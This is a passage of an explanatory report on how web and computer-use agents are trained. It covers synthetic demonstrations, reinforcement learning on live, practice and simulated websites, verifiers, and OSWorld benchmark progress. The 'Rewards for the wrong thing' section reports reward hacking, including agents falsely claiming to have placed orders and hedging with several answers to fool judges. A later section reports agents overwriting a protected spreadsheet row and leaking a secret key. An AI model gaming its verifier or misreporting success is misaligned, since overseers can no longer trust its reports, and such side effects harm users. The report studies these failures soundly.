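| Pipeline | Websites | Attempts | Trajectories after filtering |
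|---|---|---|---|
| InSTA | 150,000 | 150,000 | 7,463 |
| Explorer | 49,000 addresses | 175,000 | 94,000 |
| FaraGen | 70,000 domains | Not stated | 145,000 |
| BrowserForge | About 200,000 | 203,238 | About 20,000 used in training |
| MolmoWeb (main agent pipelines) | Up to 2,400 domains | Not stated | 105,000 |

The designs also differ in how thoroughly they cover each site. BrowserForge visits each site once and Explorer averages fewer than two trajectories per site, while AutoSurfer collects up to 1,000 tasks from a single site. A student model trained on one visit to each of many shops can learn what checkouts have in common, but it needs many visits to a particular shop to learn where the returns form is on that site.

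### Human and synthetic demonstrations of the same tasks

One might expect human demonstrations to be the better teaching material, since people are still good at using websites. Gupta and colleagues tested this by collecting 2,700 trajectories from people and 2,700 from agents that read the accessibility tree, using the same instructions for both. They trained the same model on each set. They also compared the full human and synthetic parts of an earlier version of their dataset, which covered different tasks. The scores are percentages of tasks completed:

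| Training data | Trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, same tasks | 2,700 | 35.4 | 9.0 | 19.8 |
| Synthetic, same tasks | 2,700 | 53.0 | 16.8 | 24.4 |
| All human | 28,000 | 27.8 | 13.2 | Not tested |
| All synthetic | 106,000 | 67.8 | 22.0 | Not tested |
| Human and synthetic | 134,000 | 68.5 | 21.4 | Not tested |

On the same tasks, the synthetic trajectories did better on all three benchmarks. Adding 28,000 human trajectories to them made almost no difference.

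Gupta and colleagues suggest two reasons why people's trajectories are longer and contain more detours than the agent's. People explore more, especially on unfamiliar sites. The agent can read labels and structure in the accessibility tree that are hard to see on the screen, which lets it take a more direct route.

The first explanation fits the other evidence fairly well. In the final dataset, human trajectories average 20.8 steps and those from the basic agent average 11.4, although the tasks weren't all the same. AutoSurfer's student models also improved when the pipeline removed unnecessary steps. Cutting the detours out of the human trajectories and training on them again would test the explanation directly.

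The second explanation is plausible but harder to separate from the first. An agent with better information should make fewer detours, so both explanations predict shorter trajectories. Telling them apart would require comparing teachers that read the tree with equally capable teachers that see only screenshots.

The recording method may also explain part of the gap. The agents wrote down a thought before each action, but people just clicked, so a model had to generate their thoughts afterwards. People also scrolled by varying amounts, while the agents always scrolled by a full screen. These differences affect how easy a trajectory is to copy but have little to do with who is better at shopping. BrowserForge's results suggest that the written reasoning matters somewhat, because rewriting it in a consistent style raised the score from 31.0 to 33.3 percent.

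The scoring may also be biased, because Gupta and colleagues filtered their synthetic trajectories with the same WebVoyager verifier that later scored the students on that benchmark. A student could therefore learn to produce whatever that verifier tends to accept. This can't fully explain the synthetic data's advantage, because the synthetic data also did better on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different verifier. Gupta and colleagues also modelled some of their tasks on the benchmarks, which may have helped the large synthetic set but can't explain the result for the matched sets, whose instructions were identical.

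Human and synthetic data each help more on tests that resemble them. Multimodal-Mind2Web checks whether a model chooses the same action as a Mind2Web crowdworker at each step. Explorer's larger student model got 43.0 percent of these steps right after training on synthetic trajectories alone, 49.5 percent after training on Mind2Web's much smaller human set, and 54.3 percent after training on both. When Trabucco and colleagues added InSTA's synthetic data to all the available human training data, it made little difference on the usual human-made tests. It more than doubled the share of correct steps on 500 new sites, where the correct answers came from InSTA's own trajectories.

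The matched experiment shows that developers can train a fairly capable web agent with almost no human demonstrations, which is enough to support the second premise. It doesn't show that synthetic demonstrations are better in general.

### What the student gets from the teacher

When a model learns from another model's attempts, the most obvious source of skill is a stronger teacher. Faisal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate training data for a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 194 tasks from WebArena, GPT-4.1 completed 25.8 percent. The smaller model completed 9.4 percent before training and 24.2 percent afterwards, nearly matching its teacher, though on the same websites that had supplied the training data.

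The student's gains in BrowserForge depended on filtering as well as on the teacher's ability. The student gained nothing from the teacher's unfiltered attempts, and filtering added about seven points with the same teacher. In principle, filtering can make a student better than its teacher. If a teacher completes half its tasks, a student that learns only from the successful attempts may complete more than half. But in BrowserForge, a model with 235 billion parameters verified the attempts and another large model rewrote the reasoning, so the student still learned from larger models, including ones other than the teacher.

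The pipeline can also give the teacher information that the student won't have. MolmoWeb's teacher had the accessibility tree, and AutoSurfer's had a record of an earlier route through the site. Explorer gets a similar advantage by writing the final instruction after the attempt, since describing a completed purchase is much easier than completing one from a description. This may be why Explorer's two students completed 17 and 18 percent of 100 tasks from its own pipeline, slightly more than the 16 percent completed by GPT-4o, which had generated their training data. On the 83 live tasks from the separate benchmark, GPT-4o did better than both students, completing 25.3 percent against 19.3 percent for the better student.

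AutoSurfer's comparison with SynthAgent gives some idea of how much this information helps. Faisal and colleagues used SynthAgent's web agent for their refinement stage and kept its training settings, but explored the sites more thoroughly and supplied the earlier routes as hints. Their student completed 24.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.6 percent for a student trained on SynthAgent's data. The difference is nine tasks out of 194, which is suggestive at best. In the same test, a student trained on Explorer's data scored only 4.6 percent, below the untrained model. This is weak evidence about how Explorer performs in its usual use, because its method found fewer than two tasks per website on these few sites.

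These pipelines mostly transfer browsing skill from large models to small ones, and filters and hints make the transfer more efficient. They can produce data cheaply because large models can already use websites passably well. This is an advantage over robotics, where most demonstrations still start with a person controlling the robot. But the low cost per trajectory is weaker evidence about the best web agents, because they have no stronger model to copy.

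### More trajectories, or better ones

Gupta and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With 1 percent of the earlier dataset, their model scored 44.5 percent on WebVoyager and 11.7 percent on Online-Mind2Web. With 10 percent of the data, it scored 63.2 and 20.4 percent, and with the full dataset, 68.5 and 21.9 percent. The last tenfold increase in data added 1.5 points on Online-Mind2Web, or four or five tasks out of 300.

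BrowserForge seems to show that models keep improving with more data. Its smaller model completed 25.7 percent of the Online-Mind2Web tasks before training, 27.3 percent after training on 100,000 steps of data, and 33.3 percent after 200,000. Tang and colleagues see no sign of the improvement levelling off.

The two results are easier to reconcile when both are counted in trajectories. BrowserForge's 200,000 steps come from about 20,000 trajectories, and a tenth of MolmoWeb's earlier dataset is about 13,000 trajectories, so BrowserForge's curve stops not far beyond the point where MolmoWeb's begins to flatten. The choice of sites may also matter, because a model may learn less from repeated visits to one site than from visits to new ones. MolmoWeb's final dataset repeatedly uses the same 2,600 domains, while every BrowserForge trajectory comes from a new site.

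To isolate the effect of the data source, Tang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on BrowserForge data and another on an equal amount of existing public trajectories, then tested both on Multimodal-Mind2Web. The model chose the right action in 41.3 percent of steps with BrowserForge data and 32.7 percent with the public data. It had scored 38.2 percent before this training, so the public trajectories apparently made it worse. Tang and colleagues credit both the variety of sites and their cleaning process, but this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

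SynWeaver argues for covering a few sites carefully. Its crawler clicks through a website and maps pages that do different things, along with the actions that lead from one to another. For the five WebArena sites, the map contained 559 page states and 794 transitions. A model uses this map to propose tasks, since it shows, for example, that a menu leads to a returns form. If an attempt at a task runs into trouble, a stronger model can revise both the task and the trajectory so that they still match.

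This produced 822 trajectories, which Wang and colleagues compared with sets of 1,000 from each of three other pipelines. The student model trained on their 822 trajectories completed 19.9 percent of 226 WebArena tasks, and the best competitor, trained on SynthAgent's data, completed 16.8 percent. On WebVoyager, whose sites were not in the training data, the two models scored 27.1 and 22.4 percent. The student model had scored 13.4 percent there before this training, so some of what it learned on five sites transferred to new ones.

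That is decent evidence that better trajectories can make up for slightly fewer of them. It doesn't show that a small, careful set beats a huge one, because 822 and 1,000 are nearly the same size. The other pipelines' trajectories were also already public, so SynWeaver may have benefited from newer teachers. SynWeaver did worst on the maps site, where the crawler had recorded only 16 transitions. This fits the idea that coverage matters, although SynthAgent's data did better there without a map of the site.

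### What successful examples leave out

Successful trajectories contain few moments when the agent is badly stuck, so a student model trained only on them may not learn what to do when a click fails. The failures of BrowserForge's smaller model fit this explanation. Of 100 runs on Online-Mind2Web, 29 involved clicking the same spot at least four times with no effect, 22 involved going back repeatedly, and 20 ended in a long stretch of scrolling. Only 11 finished properly, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 33 percent unless the benchmark's verifier passed runs that reached the right page but never stopped.

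But the student can produce new examples itself. With one attempt at each task, MolmoWeb completed 78.2 percent of WebVoyager and 35.3 percent of Online-Mind2Web. When Gupta and colleagues gave it four attempts and counted the best one, the scores rose to 94.7 and 60.5 percent, well above its teacher's scores with a single attempt. They suggest training the model on its own best attempts or using reinforcement learning. Either would let it learn on the pages where it gets stuck, without a stronger teacher. It would still need a verifier to identify successful attempts, and in this experiment the benchmark's own verifier selected them.

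## Practice on live and simulated websites

Practice exposes a model to situations missing from its teacher's successful attempts. Suppose a model is asked to find a kettle under £40, and it often sets the shop's price filter without noticing that the filter has failed. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, so it will sometimes reach results that include a £46 kettle. Attempts in which it sets the filter again are more likely to end with a kettle under £40, so the reward makes this behaviour more common without anyone having to label the step where the model checked its work.

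### Scoring attempts against each other

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Suppose the model tries to order the kettle eight times and the verifier accepts two of the attempts. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Each attempt's raw advantage is its reward minus the mean, so the successes get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25. Most versions then divide the raw advantage by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

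Leaving aside some safeguards, training then raises

Σ A(τ) · Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where the first sum runs over the attempts, the second runs over the steps of each attempt, and A(τ) is the attempt's advantage. Imitation on filtered data uses the same expression with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so it learns nothing from the six failed orders. Here, their negative advantage makes the actions in them less probable. Unusual results also count for more. If seven of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have a raw advantage of only +0.125, and the single failure would have −0.875.

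If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both results is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 90 percent if the model succeeds on 25 percent of attempts, but only 8 percent if it succeeds on 1 percent. Developers therefore usually start with some imitation, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn from practice.

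The method also gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If a successful order included a pointless visit to the returns page, the update makes that visit more likely too. Over many attempts this effect should roughly cancel out, because failed orders include pointless visits as well. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a way to assign credit more precisely. A model answers a set of questions about each page the agent visited, and the page's score goes to the actions the agent took there.

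### What practice added to imitation

*OpenWebRL* allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of training. Its developers first trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 412 successful trajectories from a model with 235 billion parameters. The small model then practised on about 2,200 tasks on live websites, in groups of five attempts, with GPT-4.1 as the verifier. The scores are percentages of tasks completed:

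| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| After imitation | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| Large teacher | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 |

The student model surpassed its teacher on all three benchmarks, although it had some outside help from GPT-4.1's evaluations. This matters for the best web agents because they have no stronger model to copy but can still practise.

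The developers also tested whether the model needed only its own successes as examples. They continued training the same starting model by imitation alone, using the attempts that the verifier accepted. Its success rate in tests eventually fell below 30 percent, while the version trained with reinforcement learning passed 50 percent. The reinforcement-learning run also replaced groups in which every attempt got the same reward, but this difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

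During practice, the average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9, but the model wrote more at certain steps. It summarised what it had already tried at 21.4 percent of steps, up from 14.5, and diagnosed an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, at 23.7 percent, up from 14.2. It also checked the user's conditions one by one more often. The developers counted these habits by searching for typical phrases, so the figures don't measure whether the model's checks were right. The habits were already present early in training.

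Recovery also depends on the feedback the model gets after a mistake. *OpenWebRL*'s harness adds a short message after each action, for example that a click caused no visible change. A version trained without these messages scored 8 points lower on Online-Mind2Web.

### What an attempt on a live site costs

*OpenWebRL* ran 80 to 100 browsers at once and collected about 54,000 attempts. The main training run took about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, or roughly 20 seconds of one chip's time per attempt. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge cost about $545 for 43,200 calls, or 1.3 cents each. The developers also trained a small open model to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts. An agent that practised with this model as the judge averaged 68.3 percent, compared with 68.4 percent with GPT-4.1.

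Live practice is therefore affordable, but it suits some tasks better than others. An agent that practised the whole kettle order on a real shop would buy a kettle every time it succeeded. The shop would also change between attempts. If the first of eight attempts bought the last suitable kettle, the other seven would be harder, and comparing their rewards would be unfair.

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes real websites as unsuitable for reinforcement learning because logins, rate limits and changing data prevent a program from setting up, inspecting or resetting them. *OpenWebRL*'s results suggest that this is too strong for tasks such as finding and comparing products, but the objection is fair for tasks that change something, such as placing an order.

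### Building websites for practice

Wang and colleagues had AI agents build 94 practice web applications modelled on real products. A program can read, replace or restore all the data in each one, so the same mail application can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Each session has its own data, so agents that practise at the same time can't see or undo each other's changes.

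This makes attempts very easy to repeat. A program can reset the practice shop by restoring the starting records, which should take seconds at most, whereas somebody has to empty a robot's kettle and put it back. Extra copies of the shop are only more files and sessions, and they all start identical. *OpenWebRL* gave each browser one processor core and 4 GB of memory. At that size, a thousand parallel attempts would need a thousand cores and 4 TB of memory, which a developer can rent. Running the model for these attempts would probably cost more than running the browsers.

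Access to the site's data also makes success easier to check. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoWebWorld* that after a click on "Add to basket", the page may look right even though the basket holds the wrong quantity or lacks a discount. On a practice site, a program can catch such errors by reading the order data.

Each task still needs a program that checks whether it was completed. In CUA-Gym, one agent creates the starting state and a correctly finished state, while another writes the scoring program from the task description. The second agent can't see the scripts that created the two states, so it has less opportunity to reward one way of doing the task over others. The system keeps a task only if the scoring program distinguishes the two states, and then has a strong model attempt the task to check that it is possible. This produced 32,112 tasks for the 94 web applications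 and 16 desktop programs.

Wang and colleagues first trained two models on successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning to train them on 10,858 of these tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of the desktop benchmark, the smaller model's score rose from 54.5 to 62.1 percent and the larger one's from 62.2 to 72.6 percent. On WebArena, which was kept out of the training data, the smaller model gained only 3.7 points and the larger one 2.0. Expanding the practice set from 10 to 80 applications brought gains that more attempts on the same applications did not.

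### Generating the site and the answer together

AutoWebWorld starts with a finite state machine, which lists the states a website can be in, the actions available in each state, and the state each action leads to. A state s = (p, σ) consists of a page p and the values σ of that page's variables. For example, p might be the checkout page, and σ might record one kettle in the basket and no delivery option selected. A rule T gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a), after an action a.

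A language model writes this specification, and coding agents turn it into a working website. An ordinary search program then explores possible sequences of actions, shortest first, and records those that reach a goal. These sequences are guaranteed to be correct under the site's rules, so no model has to judge whether they succeeded. A browser then replays each sequence, and the system discards any that don't work on the finished site.

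Wu and colleagues produced 29 websites and 11,663 verified trajectories in this way for about $447, or $0.04 per trajectory. Designing and building the sites cost about $109, just under $4 per site. The largest expense, $272, was for using a model to write the thoughts that accompany the steps.

Many of the trajectories were close variants of each other, so Wu and colleagues trained on only 1,215 of them, along with extra examples of where to click. They applied group-relative scoring to individual steps, not whole tasks, so the model got little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on WebVoyager rose from 5.6 to 27.4 percent, compared with 26.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open agent of the same size, and 26.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

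These scores are low partly because the test allowed only 15 actions. *OpenWebRL* lists a score of 66.4 percent for the same UI-TARS agent on WebVoyager with 100 steps. Training on just 256 examples raised the Qwen model's score to 17.6 percent and produced more than half the total gain. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning basic habits, such as writing valid actions, and less from the range of generated sites.

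### How close the copies come

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) copy specific real websites in *WebAnything*. Their agents click through a site, record what each action does, and build a working copy. A separate agent then compares it with the original to find differences. For the 84 of 244 copies with recorded model costs, the average was $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and other expenses.

The copies look better than they work, so an agent practising on one may click the right button and see nothing happen. In a blind comparison, annotators viewed 14 pages from five of the copies alongside versions that people had built with the help of coding agents. They judged the automatic copies closer to the original on 12 pages and called the other two ties. But the automatic copies supported only 75 percent of the required functions and passed 63 percent of all tests, compared with 80 and 77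 percent for the versions people had built.

The agents that build the sites often miss these faults. In 229 pairs of reports, the builder passed its own work 219 times, but the independent checks found faults in 39. The copies in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) aren't identical to the originals either, but the paper describes their functional structure as good enough for training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that agents learned better when the developers checked that tasks were possible, validated the site's state and gave more detailed rewards.

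Practice copies can thus be identical to each other without exactly matching the real shop. Comparing attempts fairly only requires the copies to match each other, but how well the skill transfers to real sites depends on how closely the copies resemble them. Training on imperfect copies can still improve performance elsewhere. When Xie and colleagues trained a small model by imitation on 5,856 trajectories from their copies, its success rate on a version of WebArena rose by 13.3 percentage points.

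### Models that write the next page

A learned simulator is a language model that reads the pages and actions so far and writes the page that would probably come next, sampling from P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). It doesn't need the website's code. If the agent clicks "Add to basket", the simulator writes a plausible basket page. The agent can safely try irreversible actions, and it can return to any earlier page and try something else.

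Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained such a simulator on about 1.06 million trajectories, most of them from real websites. They then generated 8,000 successful trajectories inside it and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them. The model's score rose from 49.4 to 59.3 percent on MiniWoB++, a set of short tasks on simple artificial pages, and from 9.8 to 20.7 percent on WebArena. It remained below GPT-4o, which scored 64.3 percent on MiniWoB++ and 26.6 percent on WebArena. The WebArena gain was uneven, with the score on forum tasks rising from 5.0 to 23.3 percent and the score on a miscellaneous group falling slightly.

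*WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to explore several actions from each page. The search favours branches that a scoring model rates highly and branches it has rarely tried. It produces successful trajectories and "rollback" trajectories, in which the agent takes a wrong turn, recognises it and goes back. Training on about 4,000 simulated trajectories of both kinds, together with 15,000 exercises in describing web pages and predicting changes, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a subset of WebArena from 2.2 to 14.9 percent.

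Gao and colleagues compare this with the same model trained on larger sets. AgentTrek's trajectories follow online tutorials, and OS-Genesis collected its trajectories by exploring WebArena's own sites. Without the page exercises, the simulated set does no better than either of them:

| Training trajectories | Without page exercises | With page exercises |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek, 20,000 | 9.7% | 11.9% |
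| OS-Genesis, 7,400 | 11.2% | 14.9% |
| WebSynthesis, about 4,000 | 9.7% | 14.9% |

The simulated trajectories therefore matched a larger set from actual websites but did not outperform it under equal conditions. Gao and colleagues had also trained the simulator on WebArena's sites, so the result doesn't show that it can replace unfamiliar ones.

The rollback examples were more clearly useful. Without the page exercises, an agent trained only on successful trajectories scored 6.0 percent, and adding the rollback examples raised this to 9.7 percent. An agent trained only on rollback examples scored just 1.5 percent, apparently because it learned to go back too readily. So imitation can teach some recovery if the examples include mistakes.

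The main weakness of simulators is that they can show pages the real website would not. Xiao and colleagues found that theirs tends to predict too often that the agent's actions will succeed. It might show a kettle in the basket when a real shop would say it had sold out, and an agent trained on that page would have no reason to check. The simulator's errors also compound over a long attempt, as an agent's do. Gao and colleagues list this among several unsolved problems for reinforcement learning inside a simulator.

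### Rewards for the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning also strengthens behaviour that the verifier accepts by mistake. Suppose that among eight attempts to order a kettle, the verifier accepts two real successes and one attempt in which the model only claims to have placed the order. The mean reward is now 0.375, and the false success gets the same raw advantage as the real ones, +0.625. If claiming success is easier than ordering a kettle, the model will do it more and more often, which researchers call reward hacking. Verifier errors are therefore more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in filtering a fixed set of trajectories, because the fixed set doesn't change in response to the errors.

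*OpenWebRL* reports that this happened when a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was the judge. The agent earned higher rewards in training but did much worse in tests. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent that answers questions by searching began to hedge or give several answers at once, and the judge sometimes accepted them. An agent asked to find the cheapest kettle might likewise name three. Comparing the response with a stored answer prevents this but also rejects correct answers that use a different name.

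Even a good judge may be less reliable on unfamiliar attempts. The judge trained in *OpenWebRL* agreed with GPT-4.1 on 90 percent of 500 attempts by the paper's own agents. On a benchmark of attempts by other agents, only 73 percent of the attempts it accepted were real successes, though the benchmark lacked some of the information the judge normally receives. *CLIFT* calls the verifier the bottleneck for improving open web agents through reinforcement learning. The third premise, that agents can easily repeat attempts and programs can check them, is therefore strong for practice sites. On live sites, agents can still repeat attempts easily, but checking them usually depends on a fallible model.

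Programs can also accept wrong results. One that checks only whether an order contains the right kettle will accept an order for two kettles and an extended warranty. On a CUA-Gym site, a scoring program can compare all the data before and after the attempt, which makes unwanted changes visible, but its author still has to decide which changes matter.

Other difficulties appear only on live sites, which often block agents or fail to load. A practice shop has no reason to block its visitors. Tests of transfer can hide this problem. Wu and colleagues used only the nine most stable WebVoyager sites, so their 27.4 percent result is weak evidence of how agents perform on sites that often block them.

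A program cannot check the results of some tasks. It can confirm that a kettle costs less than £40 and holds 1.7 litres, but not that it is the one the user's mother would like best. A model can estimate her preference, with the same risk of reward hacking. The user can judge it better, but is unlikely to rate eight kettles every time the agent practises.

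## How quickly browsing and computer-use scores have risen

In April 2024, the best AI system completed about 12 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer. In August 2026, a single model completed 86 percent of a corrected version, a higher share than people managed in the original study. Most of those tasks take a person only a few minutes. On a newer benchmark whose tasks typically take more than an hour, the best published score is 44 percent.

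### From one shop to a whole computer

WebShop, from 2022, is the benchmark closest to the kettle order. The agent gets a written request and has to find and buy a matching product in a simulated shop. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* lists about 12,000 WebShop tasks in its comparison of benchmarks, but they share one template and one scoring function, so an agent can do well by learning one shop's routine.

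WebArena has 812 tasks, built from 241 templates, set on working copies of several everyday websites, including a forum and a map service. Depending on the task, a program compares the agent's answer with a stored one, checks which page the agent ended on, or inspects the site's data.

OSWorld tests agents on a whole computer. Its 369 tasks include joining two data files and changing the line spacing in a document, and some require several applications. Each task starts from a fixed state, and when the agent finishes, a script checks the resulting files, settings or pages. People completed 72.36 percent of the tasks, while the best early model completed 12.24 percent.

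Over the next fifteen months, other developers reported about 300 faults in the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. Some websites had changed their layout or started blocking agents. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as a request for a purple background that didn't say which purple. Some scripts rejected correct work. For example, one task was to double the line spacing of a document's first two paragraphs. An agent could reasonably change or ignore the blank line between them, but the script didn't accept both.

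This qualifies the third premise, that programs can check an agent's work cheaply. Running the checks costs very little, but XLANG Lab found that making them reliable "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

### A year on the corrected benchmark

The corrected version is called OSWorld-Verified. Its record is fairly consistent because the benchmark's own team verifies the results. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a web-agent company's copy of the official figures, includes these scores for single models that operate the computer through the screen, without writing code:

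| Date | Model | Developer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | H Company | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0% |

The best single model's success rate rose from 44 to 86 percent in about a year. A more complex system, which can also write code, reached 90.2 percent in July 2026.

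Agents passed the human score of 72 percent in April 2026, but that score comes from the original study. People may have lost marks there to the same ambiguous instructions and faulty scripts that XLANG Lab later fixed, so they might do better on the corrected tasks. Agents are probably close to human level on short tasks like these, but they may not have passed it.

The scores also depend on the test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9 percent of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9 percent with a limit of 100. In December 2025, one system scored 72.6 percent by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them, but 66.0 percent with one attempt. Most entries come from a single run of about 360 tasks. Chance could shift a score of 86 percent by three or four points either way, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

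### Tasks that take an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF, matching receipts in an email account with bank charges, and finding missing personal details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent also has to raise an inconsistency in the evidence with the user, who is simulated by a language model.

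Two annotators completed each task to check that it was possible. The tasks use copies of 31 websites, including email and banking services, which avoids the changes and blocks that had damaged the original benchmark.

Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. Programs check most of them, and language models judge the rest, which account for 11.5 percent of the total score. The benchmark reports full completion and a partial score. Epoch AI defines full completion as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints passed per task, with some checkpoints counting more than others. An agent that gets most of every expense claim right but always enters the wrong account code would have a high partial score and no full completions.

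The first three rows below come from the paper's tests, and the others from a later leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. All of them allowed the agent 500 steps:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% |

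The top score is uncertain, because the leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 5 at 31.43 percent with the same settings. Each of the model's five effort settings appears twice, with gaps of 3 to 13 points between the two scores, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain the difference. The leaderboard omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Snorkel AI lists on other benchmarks, so the best systems of autumn 2026 may score above 44 percent.

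Even the lower figure for Opus 5 is well above Opus 4.8's score, but the two models are practically tied on OSWorld-Verified, at 83.4 and 83.5 percent. That short benchmark has apparently become too easy to show this progress.

Opus 4.8 passed all the checkpoints in 20.6 percent of the tasks but averaged 54.8 percent of the credit overall, so it must have earned about 43 percent of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. A claim that is 43 percent right may save the user very little work, because she still has to find out which parts are wrong.

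The two scores also show how strongly errors cluster. If an agent had an independent 54.8 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million. Opus 4.8 completed about one in five, so it must have handled some tasks almost perfectly and done badly on others.

In these runs, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, roughly as much as paying a person $45 an hour to do the median task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task but finished fewer tasks.

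*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) also extends the original benchmark. Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals each, and the agent has to complete each subgoal before it can attempt the next. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent. Many of the tasks use unfamiliar programs or unusual versions of Linux, so the score suggests that the model's skill transfers reasonably well beyond the standard test computer. The model scored much lower on OSWorld 2.0, perhaps because the tasks there hide more information and sometimes change partway through. The two benchmarks also score agents differently, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the tasks.

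### Losing track of the task

Earlier agents often failed because they clicked in the wrong place. The agents tested in the OSWorld 2.0 paper could usually click and write code well enough, but lost track of what the task required.

Agents sometimes missed new information. In a task about purchase orders, a team chat message changed one of the rules while the agent was reading another request. A later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. The agent saw the chat but didn't update its plan. In another task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete visa document application when they should have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

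Over hundreds of steps, the agent's summaries of its work also left out details such as the exact amounts for the expense claim. Agents tended to treat submitting a form as proof that it was right. They spent less than 7 percent of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors, though the paper doesn't measure what share of their errors they fixed.

Some tasks required specialist knowledge. An agent that had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing produced something that looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions. In a booking task, the agent was too slow. It had to close an advertisement that kept moving around the screen, which a person would do without thinking, but by the time it had decided to click the close button, the button had moved.

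All these problems have more time to occur in longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10 percent of the tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that were longer.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 often edited the underlying files directly, which was quick, but in the purchase-order task it overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed an approval recorded elsewhere.

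Some mistakes affected things outside the task. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another used up the computer's remaining disk space. The fifth premise, that a user can undo most single errors online, still looks reasonable for a mistake like ordering the wrong kettle. A user can also cancel a leaked key, but only after noticing the leak.

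### Comparing fields by time horizon

A score of 86 percent on two-minute tasks is hard to compare with 44 percent on tasks that take more than an hour. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a common scale called the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR assumes that the chance of success is

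P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tasks give a b of about 0.6.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 minutes and attempts a 40-minute task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so log₂ h − log₂ t = −2, and

P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)) ≈ 0.23

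The model would succeed about 23 percent of the time. Many unsupervised uses are estimated to require a 95 percent success rate. With b = 0.6, the model reaches that rate only on tasks about one-thirtieth as long as its 50 percent horizon, which here means 20 seconds.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from published scores in several fields. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, estimated from OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

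METR suggests that poor tools may explain part of the gap. OSWorld's developers had found inaccurate clicks in more than 75 percent of 550 failed attempts. But the gap also appeared on WebArena, where agents could read the page as text and relied less on accurate clicks.

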